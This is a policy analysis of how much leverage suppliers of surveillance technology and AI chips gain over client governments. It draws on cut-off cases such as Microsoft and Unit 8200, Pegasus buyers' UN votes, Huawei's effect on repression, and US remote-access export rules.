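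Audio files are easy to move because any large cloud company can store them. The analysis tools built around them are harder to move, and nobody has reported how long the unit took to rebuild them. SC Media reported that an Israeli official played down the effect of Microsoft's decision. But in October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* described reports that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The defence had asked the court to stop authenticating six recordings. So the cut-off still caused some difficulty a year later, though for a court case rather than for surveillance.

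The decision was also narrow. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft went on supplying other products to the defence ministry, including for military purposes. Microsoft has since promised stricter human rights checks on contracts with security bodies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026), a Hebrew-language report for the Israeli news site ynet. The EFF, an American digital rights group, asked Microsoft's rivals Google and Amazon how they were meeting their own human rights commitments, but neither gave a substantive answer.

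### Phone-hacking tools in Serbia and Italy

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells equipment that police use to unlock and copy phones in their possession. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used it on the phones of journalists and activists and then installed spyware on some of them. Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. No one has established how long Serbian police went without such a tool, or what they used next.

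Cellebrite's earlier withdrawals suggest that customers can keep using a product after its supplier stops selling to them. The company announced in 2020 that it would leave China and in 2021 that it would leave Russia. The Intercept later found Chinese police still buying its products, and Haaretz reported in 2022 that Russian investigators were still using theirs. A phone-unlocking kit can work without a connection to its maker. It becomes less useful as new phones and software versions appear, but police can still open the older phones that many people carry.

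Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, had sold its Graphite spyware to Italy's intelligence services. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with it, including an Italian newspaper editor and members of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Paragon and Italy suspended the service in February and later ended the contracts. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee described this as a mutual decision, but Paragon said it ended the contracts after the authorities declined its offer of a way to check whether its system had been used against the editor.

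If Paragon's account is right, this is one of the few cases in which a supplier tied a specific demand to a cut-off and the client accepted the cut-off rather than meet the demand. The committee found that the services had lawfully spied on the rescue activists but found no sign that they had spied on the editor. Italian security officials had national security reasons for keeping a foreign company out of their records. They may also have thought they could manage without Graphite, but there is no public information about a replacement.

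NSO's record is harder to check. In 2021 the company said it had dropped five customers for misuse since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. According to court filings unsealed in 2024, the number was ten. NSO has named almost none of these customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a former client changed its behaviour or bought a competing product.

Calcalist reported in November 2021 that Israel's defence ministry had then cut the list of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37, leaving out Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. Weeks later the Canadian research group Citizen Lab named Saudi Arabia as a likely customer for Predator. Saudi Arabia may have had a substitute for Pegasus before Israel shortened its list. If so, a second lapse like the one in 2020 would have been much less disruptive.

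### China's police lose American suppliers

American companies supplied much of the software, servers and chips that Chinese police built their systems on. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, traced what happened when some of them left. IBM had licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell Chinese police i2, a program that finds connections among people, calls and payments. IBM says it cut ties in 2014. By April 2015 Landasoft was showing its own version of i2 at a closed exhibition in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained around a million people, mostly Uyghurs.

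According to leaked emails and records, Landasoft had copied i2. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote. Police in Xinjiang signed contracts that autumn, and the software became part of the platform that marked people for interrogation and detention. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them. The replacement took at most about sixteen months and did not restrain the abuse. IBM says it knew of no dealings between Landasoft and Xinjiang's police.

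Other American products were harder to copy. Engineers told Kang that foreign database and server software was irreplaceable because it performed better and was compatible with systems American companies had built. Sales slowed considerably from 2019, after the United States imposed sanctions over Xinjiang. Yet contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common. Many are with third parties, and losing the manufacturer's support is much less serious when a local company can do the repairs.

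The clearest sign of a lasting shortage was in AI chips. The United States restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell within the limits, including the A800. The United States restricted those too in October 2023. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams in this period. The teams wanted to use large language models to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles that might predict who would cause trouble.

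In the 2024 documents, the researchers discussed "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the chips most AI runs on). They then turned to knowledge graphs, stored maps of people and their connections that need far less computing power than a language model. They also looked for ways to get more out of the A800 GPUs they already had. Benson and Goldstein conclude that progress appears to have slowed.

The shortage is well documented, because Geedge's own staff complained about it. Its cause is less certain, since Chinese demand for chips was rising at the same time, and a research team may have other reasons to prefer a simpler method. Benson and Goldstein advocate stricter export controls, but they expect them only to cause delays and say Beijing will find workarounds. Some chips also still get through. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists restricted American-designed hardware in the purchasing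 records of Chinese universities between July 2025 and January 2026, though none of the buyers was a police force.

### What sets the replacement time

| Client | Who ended service | What stopped | What replaced it | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Sandvine, 2023 | Firewall technology and support | Geedge, partly on the same hardware | No gap reported |
| Belarus | Sandvine, 2020 | Updates and technical help | Unknown | None at first |
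| Unit 8200, Israel | Microsoft, 2025 | Some storage and AI services | Reportedly Amazon | Data left before the cut-off |
| Serbia | Cellebrite, 2025 | Phone unlocking | Unknown | Unknown |
| Italy | Paragon, 2025 | Graphite spyware | Unknown | Unknown |
| Landasoft, China | IBM, 2014 | Licence to sell i2 | Landasoft's own copy | Sixteen months at most |
| Geedge, China | US government, 2023 | New AI chips | Older chips, simpler methods | Still short in 2024 |

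Journalists are more likely to hear about a replacement than about a ministry that went without one, so the known cases probably make replacement look easier than it usually is. Pakistan's replacement became public only because someone leaked Geedge's files.

Even so, Pakistan and Unit 8200 lost little for the same reason, which is that their old systems worked until the new ones were ready. The cut-off test left this out. Let W be the number of months for which the old system keeps working after the client learns that it may lose it. The loss is then roughly

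v × (T − W) + K

and just K if W is longer than T. In the earlier example of slow replacement, the loss was $156 million (4 × 24 + 60). If the old system ran for another 18 months without support, the loss would fall to $84 million (4 × 6 + 60), and a demand costing $100 million would fail. The formula treats a system as either working or not, so it understates the loss for a tool that gets worse every month.

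How long a client can keep using a product after a cutoff depends mostly on where the product runs. Sandvine's filters were installed in Belarusian data centres and kept working after the company withdrew. Spyware that needs its maker's servers stops working within days, as Saudi Arabia's did in 2020. A supplier can cut off hosted storage immediately, but Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the Guardian's first article and Microsoft's announcement of the cutoff.

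How long a client takes to replace the lost technology depends first on whether a capable rival will sell to it. Geedge and, reportedly, Amazon were available at once, whereas Chinese companies had no equal substitute for Nvidia's best chips. If a rival will sell, replacement is faster when the old hardware can run the new software, as in Pakistan, or when the client can move its data, as in Israel. A local contractor who already knows the system also helps. A client with skilled engineers can also copy the product, but an analysis program is much easier to copy than an advanced chip.

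### Whether suppliers should leave

In the two cases with the best evidence, Pakistan's firewall and Landasoft's software, the abuse continued through another vendor after the cut-off, and the new system was at least as intrusive as the old one. The same probably happened with Unit 8200's recordings. Chip restrictions on Geedge seem to have delayed a new kind of surveillance without stopping the existing kind. For Belarus, Serbia, Italy and most of the countries Sandvine left, nobody has shown that the cut-off either restrained the client or moved the abuse to another vendor.

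Those who favour leaving think it can be worthwhile even if the client continues the abuse, because the company's engineers no longer contribute to it and the company's example may influence others in the trade. American officials argued that Sandvine's case proved export controls could drive reform. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) agreed that the case showed the effect of sanctions and campaigning, but called for continued scrutiny of whether the reforms would last. Benson and Goldstein think delay is also useful because it gives democratic governments time to close back doors in Chinese-made systems and write legal safeguards.

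The argument for staying is that a supplier that stays can investigate complaints, refuse particular upgrades and insist on conditions, while its successor may do none of this. Pakistan seems to support this argument, since Geedge offered more surveillance and had fewer critics at home. But there is no public record of Sandvine using its five years in Pakistan to get the government to block less. And if Geedge had already won the contract in 2021, Sandvine could not have prevented the change by staying. In Belarus, a contract term was supposed to restrain the state, but the state ignored it.

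Staying gives a supplier influence only if the client believes the supplier might leave and would be hard to replace. Sandvine met neither condition in Pakistan. The makers of the best spyware and the best chips come much closer to meeting both, so they have more to gain from being able to stay on conditions. A company that sells filters or storage gives up little influence by leaving.

The speed of a cutoff also matters. Microsoft reviewed the allegations before it disabled anything, as a careful company would, and that gave the unit time to move its recordings elsewhere. Freezing the account on the day of the Guardian's report might have stopped the surveillance for a while, but it would have locked a government out of its own intelligence files because of a newspaper article. Every other government that stores its files with Microsoft would have noticed that the same could happen to it.

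## Do governments that buy surveillance technology align with the seller?

Suppliers rarely make open demands or cut buyers off, but they could gain influence without doing either. A government that expects to need the next upgrade or licence might take the seller's side for years even if nobody has threatened it. No single episode would reveal this influence, but it should show up in statistics and voting records.

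Claims about such influence often conflate two possible effects of surveillance equipment, a change in how a government treats its own people and a change in its foreign policy. Repression at home is poor evidence of leverage, because a government that buys a filter to censor the internet already wanted to censor it. A change in foreign policy that the seller wanted and the buyer did not would be much better evidence, but the best statistical research is about repression.

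### Repression in countries that buy from Huawei

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) used AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Most of the money was spent on telecoms and surveillance equipment. The buyers tended to be populous, poor and already receiving Chinese aid. After controlling for such factors, Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to buy.

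Carter and Carter then used generalized synthetic control to estimate what each buyer would have done without Huawei. This method identifies trends shared by countries that never received a transfer, measures how closely each buyer followed those trends before its purchase, and uses that relationship to project the buyer's path forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and what happened. They required at least five years of data before each purchase and ran the analysis separately for autocracies and democracies.

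The outcomes are ratings by country experts for V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. They cover internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and the likelihood of arrest for political posts. All four rose in autocracies after a Huawei transfer. Carter and Carter estimate that filtering, shutdowns and monitoring rose by 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and arrests by about 10 per cent. The filtering estimate is in that range for transfers of at least $10 million, at 22 per cent of the gap, but is only about 13 per cent for transfers of at least $250,000.

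In democracies the effects were small and inconsistent, averaging about 3 per cent of the gap, though filtering may have risen slightly. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, an earlier version covering only Africa, found much the same split between autocracies and democracies on that continent, where autocracies received 81 per cent of Huawei's transfers.

Carter and Carter checked whether the experts had rated countries lower just because they saw Chinese companies at work there. They tested Chinese aid, weapons and official finance in the same way and found no effect on the ratings. Growth in internet and telephone connections had no effect either. Using Freedom House's ratings gave similar results.

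Carter and Carter acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgements, that Huawei's contracts are secret, and that the data include little about what each project contained. A course for university students and a police camera network count the same if they cost the same. They argue that secrecy makes their estimates lower bounds, because some countries in the comparison group probably bought from Huawei unnoticed. They are right about that error, but another could push the estimates up. The method handles gradual trends well, but it is much less reliable when a ruler decides on a crackdown and orders the equipment as part of it. They control for protests and coup attempts, which should catch some of these cases but not all.

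Despite that doubt, this is fairly strong evidence that Huawei's equipment helps autocracies repress people online. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Gagliardone's finding that Chinese financing had not made African governments more authoritarian, because a government can get better at censorship without its political system changing.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, 2025) tested the link between crackdowns and purchases more directly. They searched company websites and news reports for sales of facial recognition technology and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. They limited the rest of their analysis to the 100 largest economies, where China had 238 deals in 83 countries and the United States had 211 in 57.

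| Average deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies (48 countries) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies (52 countries) | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Beraja and colleagues compared AI exports with exports of other advanced technologies and controlled for income and distance, since richer countries buy more from everyone. On that basis, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had publicly restricted such sales, but China showed a similar but weaker pattern in the years before those restrictions.

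Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, as they would have if these governments were preparing for it. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States.

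Countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest went on to hold less free and fair elections. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the worse elections came from governments tightening their control, and do not claim that the technology caused the decline. US sales to the same kinds of government were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is much less precise. This supports their interpretation, because it suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

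They also found that only 1 of the 21 governments that had bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. The difference is only four countries, so it is very weak evidence.

Neither study measures foreign policy. Carter and Carter suggest future research on protests, coups and regime survival, but not on whether Huawei's customers side with Beijing. The Pegasus cases are more useful here because journalists have identified the countries, the purchase dates and some of the votes.

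### Panama before and after Pegasus

Panama looks at first like a strong example of a buyer aligning with the seller's country. The Israeli company NSO sold it Pegasus in 2012, and that November Panama voted in the UN General Assembly against making Palestine a non-member observer state. The UN's *General Assembly Votes Overwhelmingly to Accord Palestine 'Non-Member Observer State' Status* gives the result as 138 to 9, with 41 abstentions. Panama was the only Latin American country among the nine.

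Israeli officials deny any exchange of spyware for votes. Newsroom Panama's *Martinelli got Pegasus in exchange for votes for Israel* retells Bergman and Mazzetti's investigation and makes the exchange explicit. It cites a person who attended a private meeting in 2010 at which Panama's president, Ricardo Martinelli, and Netanyahu reportedly discussed surveillance equipment that Martinelli wanted in return for votes at the United Nations. DIMSE, a database of Israeli military and security exports, describes the same conversation as about military and intelligence equipment and does not mention votes being offered in return.

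Panama was already voting with Israel before the sale. Cashman reported in The Jerusalem Post that Netanyahu had thanked Martinelli during that visit for a vote the week before, on whether the General Assembly should keep the Goldstone report, a UN inquiry into the fighting in Gaza, on the international agenda. A first resolution on the report had passed by 114 to 18 in November 2009, according to the United Nations (2009). The follow-up passed by 98 to 7, and Panama cast one of the seven votes against. In April 2011, also before the sale, the American Jewish Committee gave Martinelli an award. JTA's *Price for Israel support* (2011) noted that he had resisted pressure to recognise Palestine while much of Latin America was recognising it.

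A simple comparison uses the votes just before and just after the purchase, with the rest of Latin America as the group of similar non-buyers. Mexico had bought Pegasus in 2011, but excluding it would not change the result.

| Voted with Israel? | 2010, before the purchase | November 2012, after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | Yes | Yes | None |
| Any other Latin American country | No | No | None |

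The difference-in-differences estimate of the purchase's effect is Panama's change minus its neighbours' change, which is zero. If Panama had moved towards Israel and its neighbours had not, Pegasus would be one possible explanation.

This comparison could not have detected an increase in Panama's support for Israel, because Panama already sided with Israel as much as it could in 2010. The two resolutions also differed in substance. And Martinelli may already have been voting with Israel in the hope of getting surveillance equipment. He had asked American diplomats for it soon after taking office in 2009, and they had refused. A fair comparison would therefore start with Panama's votes before he became president.

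The General Assembly votes on nearly identical texts about Jerusalem and the Palestinian question every year, so a country's votes can be compared over time. DIMSE's claim that Panama has consistently voted with Israel since 1947 is too strong. The United Nations recorded Panama as abstaining in one year's vote on Jerusalem, while Israel and six other countries voted against. A full test would follow Panama's votes on these texts from several years before 2009 until several years after 2014, when Martinelli left office and Panama stopped using NSO's systems.

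Relations with Israel stayed good after the spyware was gone. Martinelli's successor, Juan Carlos Varela, signed a free trade agreement with Israel, according to the Israeli Foreign Ministry's *PM Netanyahu meets with Panamanian President Juan Carlos Varela*. Panama abstained on a 2024 resolution calling on Israel to end its occupation of Palestinian territory, according to bne IntelliNews' *Israel courts Panama at moment of deep isolation and maritime crisis*. An abstention is weaker support than a vote against, so Panama may have become somewhat less loyal without Pegasus, but it had also changed presidents, and the resolutions were different.

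The Israeli state may have been closer to the Panamanian deal than NSO has admitted. Esquivel Golcher, Jaccard and Blau found Panamanian records showing that NSO's co-founder Shalev Hulio, who had signed the Pegasus contract, entered the country on a diplomatic passport in December 2013 (*Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport*, 2026). Hulio denies the passport allegations. Even if the records are right, they show that Israel helped Hulio travel, not that it asked Panama for votes.

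The purchase and the votes are well documented. The allegation that Martinelli offered votes for equipment comes from an unnamed source, and the voting record gives little reason to think the spyware changed Panama's position.

### Mexico, India and the other buyers

The argument that Mexico aligned with Israel depends on its change from voting against Israel to abstaining. Bergman and Mazzetti link this change to Mexico's purchase of Pegasus, but the clearest shift came some six years after the purchase, under a different president. President Enrique Peña Nieto visited Israel in 2016, Netanyahu visited Mexico in 2017, and Mexico then announced that it would abstain on several pro-Palestinian resolutions.

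Other Latin American countries were moving in the same direction. *The “Mobileye Effect” in Latin America-Israel Relations, 2009-2019* (Dimant, 2022) describes a marked improvement in the region's relations with Israel alongside political crises and changes of government. In one later General Assembly dispute over Israel, Mexico abstained on an American amendment, as did Argentina, Brazil and Chile, according to a tally by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Any estimate of Pegasus's effect on Mexico's votes has to subtract this regional change.

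Mexico later moved away from Israel's position, recognising Palestinian statehood in 2023, according to Jacobin's *Mexico Has Fully Recognized the State of Palestine* (2023). Ynetnews' *Despite blowback, Mexico refuses to abandon use of Israeli spy tool* describes Mexican authorities as apparently still using Pegasus at about that time. But Israel had reportedly already removed Mexico from its list of eligible buyers, so a proponent of the leverage argument could say that Mexico no longer had a licence to protect.

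The evidence for the claims about India and Hungary is even weaker. Israel sold India Pegasus in 2017 as part of a $2 billion package of weapons and intelligence equipment. In 2019 India voted with Israel in the UN's Economic and Social Council to deny observer status to a Palestinian human rights group, as The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also reported. But this was one vote two years after the sale, and missiles were as prominent in the package as spyware. Hungary was one of the few countries that did not publicly oppose Israel's plan to annex parts of the West Bank in 2020, but Netanyahu was courting its prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, and other right-wing leaders anyway.

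UN votes by a wider group of buyers weaken the general claim that buyers align with the seller. Robinson lists ten client countries where a leaked set of phone numbers was concentrated: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Morocco, Rwanda, Mexico, India, Hungary, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. In May 2024 the General Assembly backed Palestine's bid for full membership by 143 to 9, with 25 abstentions (Fortune, 2024). Hungary was the only one of the ten to vote against. The Emirates and Bahrain had also voted against Israel's position around the start of 2023, about two years after signing the Abraham Accords, according to the Middle East Institute.

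These votes count against the idea that Pegasus sales win Israel general loyalty at the United Nations, but they do not rule out smaller favours. The Middle East Institute cautions that UN votes are often declarations with few lasting consequences, and Israel may have preferred to ask for something more useful, such as access to Saudi airspace. Some of the ten had also lost their eligibility for Israeli cyber tools by 2024, so Israel had less to withhold from them.

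### Friendly states buy from each other

Israel must license every sale of Pegasus, and it presumably licenses friends more readily than opponents. The buyers would then look more loyal to Israel than other countries do, even if the spyware had no effect on them. In a made-up example, 30 of 100 governments are friendly to an exporter and vote with it 60 per cent of the time, while the other 70 do so 20 per cent of the time. The exporter licenses spyware to 15 of the friendly governments and 7 of the others. The buyers then vote with the exporter about 47 per cent of the time and the non-buyers about 28 per cent, even though the spyware changed no votes.

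Comparing each buyer with its own past, as in Panama's case, controls for constant friendliness toward the seller but not for friendliness that is growing for other reasons. India under Narendra Modi was already moving closer to Israel, which probably explains both the arms package and the vote. Tracking votes on the same annual resolutions for several years before the purchase would show whether the shift had already begun.

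Selection bias also affects comparisons of countries that buy Chinese technology. Huawei's customers were more likely to have received Chinese aid before they bought, so a study that only counted votes would probably find them siding with China even if the purchases had no effect. Some would vote that way to protect the aid, and others because they already shared Beijing's views on controlling the internet. Beraja and colleagues found no link between Chinese aid and purchases of surveillance AI, so the bias may be smaller for surveillance AI than for telecoms networks.

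Arms sales are an older and larger trade, but their effect on alignment is just as hard to determine. Bergman and Mazzetti describe weapons exports as a long-standing tool of Israeli diplomacy, and spyware as an extension of it. But buyers also choose when to buy arms. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese arms in years of unrest, as they did with AI, while Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not change. A government putting down protests may want Chinese diplomatic cover against foreign criticism as well as Chinese weapons. It would then vote with China because of the protests, but a simple before-and-after comparison would make the weapons look like the cause.

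The best way to test whether licences win votes is to find changes in supply that had nothing to do with relations between buyer and seller. For example, Israel restricted Estonia's use of Pegasus because Russia objected, not because Estonia had offended Israel. If licences win votes, Estonia should have sided with Israel less often afterwards than similar countries that got the full product. One country is far too few for a statistical test, but the Israeli defence ministry's files may contain other cases like it.

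Israel's removal of dozens of countries from its list of eligible buyers, reported in November 2021, offers a larger sample. It came soon after the United States blacklisted NSO, so American pressure was probably one cause. A researcher could compare how countries that lost eligibility and countries that kept it voted before and after the change. If licences had been winning votes for Israel, the countries that lost eligibility should have voted with it less often afterwards. The two groups already differed, because the ministry dropped several governments with poor human rights records. The war in Gaza from October 2023 also changed many countries' votes, so the most useful evidence would come from the two years before it.

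To study whether governments that buy from Huawei align with China, a researcher could use export surges that began in China. After the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing pushed state companies to build abroad to keep up demand at home. The later expansion of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme accounted for 36 per cent of Huawei's transfers to sub-Saharan Africa in the period Carter and Carter studied. Liu and Yang used a similar approach to study trade in general.

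These surges brought roads, power stations and loans along with the telecoms equipment. If votes did move towards China, the researcher would still have to separate Huawei's effect from the effects of the other projects, for example by comparing countries that received similar loans but bought their networks from different companies.

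## How far does the record carry over to AI chips and data centres?

Saudi Arabia's Pegasus systems crashed soon after their maintenance stopped, prompting a phone call from the crown prince. An AI chip keeps running after the seller stops selling, so a cutoff would take much longer to affect its owner. American leverage over chip owners therefore depends on what they still need from the United States after delivery.

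### What the seller keeps after delivery

A chip supplier's leverage comes mainly from future deliveries. AI developers want more compute every year, and Nvidia releases a faster generation of chips about once a year, so a buyer that can't get new ones falls behind competitors who can.

Software gives a supplier less leverage. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. Nvidia could refuse to give a customer new versions, but the old ones would keep working, and the customer could probably get the new ones through somebody else. CUDA is more effective at making it hard to switch, because a developer that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest its code.

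Chips in large data centres run hot and often break, but buyers have been able to get them repaired without the supplier. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen, China, were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China, one of them up to 500 a month. Third parties also maintain many of the IBM and Dell machines that Chinese police use.

Whoever operates the data centre has the most leverage. A cloud company can close an account in minutes and can see at least who is using its chips and how heavily.

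| | Huawei's cameras | Pegasus | AI chips the client owns | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a cut-off | Keep recording, then decay | Soon fails | Keep working, fall behind newer chips | Stops at once |
| What the seller can see | Depends on the contract | Disputed | Little, unless the chip reports its location | Who uses it, and how much |
| Nearest substitute | Another vendor's platform | Another firm's spyware | Chinese or smuggled chips | Another cloud company, if the exporting state allows it |

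### The cut-off test for an owner and a renter

In the earlier examples a client lost the same amount every month. An owner of chips loses almost nothing in the first month after a cut-off and a little more in each month that follows, as the deliveries it was counting on fail to arrive. If the monthly loss grows by g every month, the total over a replacement time of T months is roughly

g × T² / 2 + K

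A renter loses the full monthly value v straight away, so the original formula, v × T + K, still fits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government's AI programme gets $20 million of value a month from its compute. If the government owns the chips, a ban on new deliveries costs it $0.5 million in the first month, $1 million in the second and so on, and moving to another maker's chips costs $50 million. If the government rents compute and one cloud company refuses to serve it, moving to another takes three months and costs $10 million. If the exporting state orders every cloud company that uses its chips to refuse service, the government has to build on Chinese chips, which takes 24 months and costs $50 million.

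| Case | Months to replace (T) | Loss from cut-off | A demand costing $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, slow replacement | 24 | $194m | can succeed |
| Owner, fast replacement | 12 | $86m | fails |
| Renter, one cloud company refuses | 3 | $70m | fails |
| Renter, every cloud company refuses | 24 | $530m | can succeed |

Halving the owner's replacement time cuts the value it loses from $144 million to $36 million, so American leverage over owners depends heavily on how soon Huawei or another supplier can deliver. Leverage over renters depends more on who orders the cutoff. Microsoft's refusal left Unit 8200 free to move its recordings elsewhere, reportedly to Amazon. The US government claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology wherever the data centres are, so it could close most of the alternatives at once. That power is much closer to Farrell and Newman's hub than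 anything in the camera trade.

### American rules since January 2025

The United States has changed course several times on how to use this power. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide tiered licensing system with new controls on some model weights. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while most other countries faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. Buyers could get more by accepting conditions, so the rule was in effect a standing promise to most of the world's governments. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to give buyers that accepted safety and security measures access to the best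 American models and to the large clusters of chips that train them.

Industry and several American allies protested. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that the Commerce Department proposed its own tiered system as a replacement in March 2026 and withdrew it just over a week later, after the American AI industry objected.

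Policy towards China meanwhile loosened. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to approved customers there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips pass through the United States for laboratory tests and are presumably subject to a 25 per cent tariff on entry. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each type of chip it covers to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and requires the buyer to screen who uses the chips remotely. The tariff raises money for the United States, but it is not leverage as defined here, because it doesn't change anything the Chinese government does.

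### Who needs a licence now

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are delivered outside China, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The Commerce Department repeated this rule in May 2026 in guidance that covered deliveries in places such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

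A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could legally rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export.

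A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes most of that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s, far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model.

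Suppose a Malaysian company rents 500 H200s to a Chinese AI developer. That is 7.9 million units, which is under the limit. If it adds 500 more in a second building and links the two so that they work as one, the total is 15.8 million and the arrangement needs a licence. An owner that takes on Chinese customers long after importing the chips needs a licence too. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

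The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports must be monthly.

| Transaction in advanced chips | Licence needed? |
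|---|---|
| Sale to China, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere | Yes |
| Sale to a data centre anywhere that rents more than 12 million units to Chinese companies | Yes, reviewed case by case |
| The same, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media | Not under the remote-access rule |
| Sale to the Gulf monarchies | Yes, as before |
| Sale to a local buyer in one of the five newly listed countries | Yes |
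| Sale to an American-owned buyer in one of those five | No, but with reports |

A Malaysian ministry that wants compute can now apply for chips of its own and wait, or rent from an American company's data centre, which can import its chips without a licence. The exemption steers buyers towards renting, which gives the United States more leverage, whether or not anyone intended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions only stopping evasion and promoting the adoption of American technology.

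The rule also openly threatens client governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may restrict their imports, require new licences, lower their status in the export control system, or put companies on the Entity List. No supplier of surveillance equipment is known to have made such an explicit threat. It is too early to know whether the threat will work, but Malaysia's experience is not encouraging. In July 2025, while Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on it, Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Sixteen months later it was on the list of five anyway, which gives other governments reason to doubt that they would benefit from cooperating.

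Sellers also resist their own government. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, had brokered chip deals with Nvidia reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the matter became a public scandal.

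### G42 and the Gulf agreements

The best example of American chips changing a client's behaviour is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. G42 had close ties to Chinese companies and used Huawei equipment. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials had pressed the Emirates about those ties. By then, sellers needed a licence to export chips to the Emirates. The next month G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. G42's investment arm then reportedly sold its Chinese holdings.

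In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments in a binding agreement, and G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its systems.

The G42 case is stronger evidence of leverage than the Saudi airspace story. G42's head publicly explained the change himself, the change was costly, and the company would probably have kept its Chinese suppliers if it could have had American chips as well. The leverage came mostly from the promise of chips that G42 did not yet have. The condition was also clever, because a client that removes the rival's equipment will take longer to replace the American equipment later.

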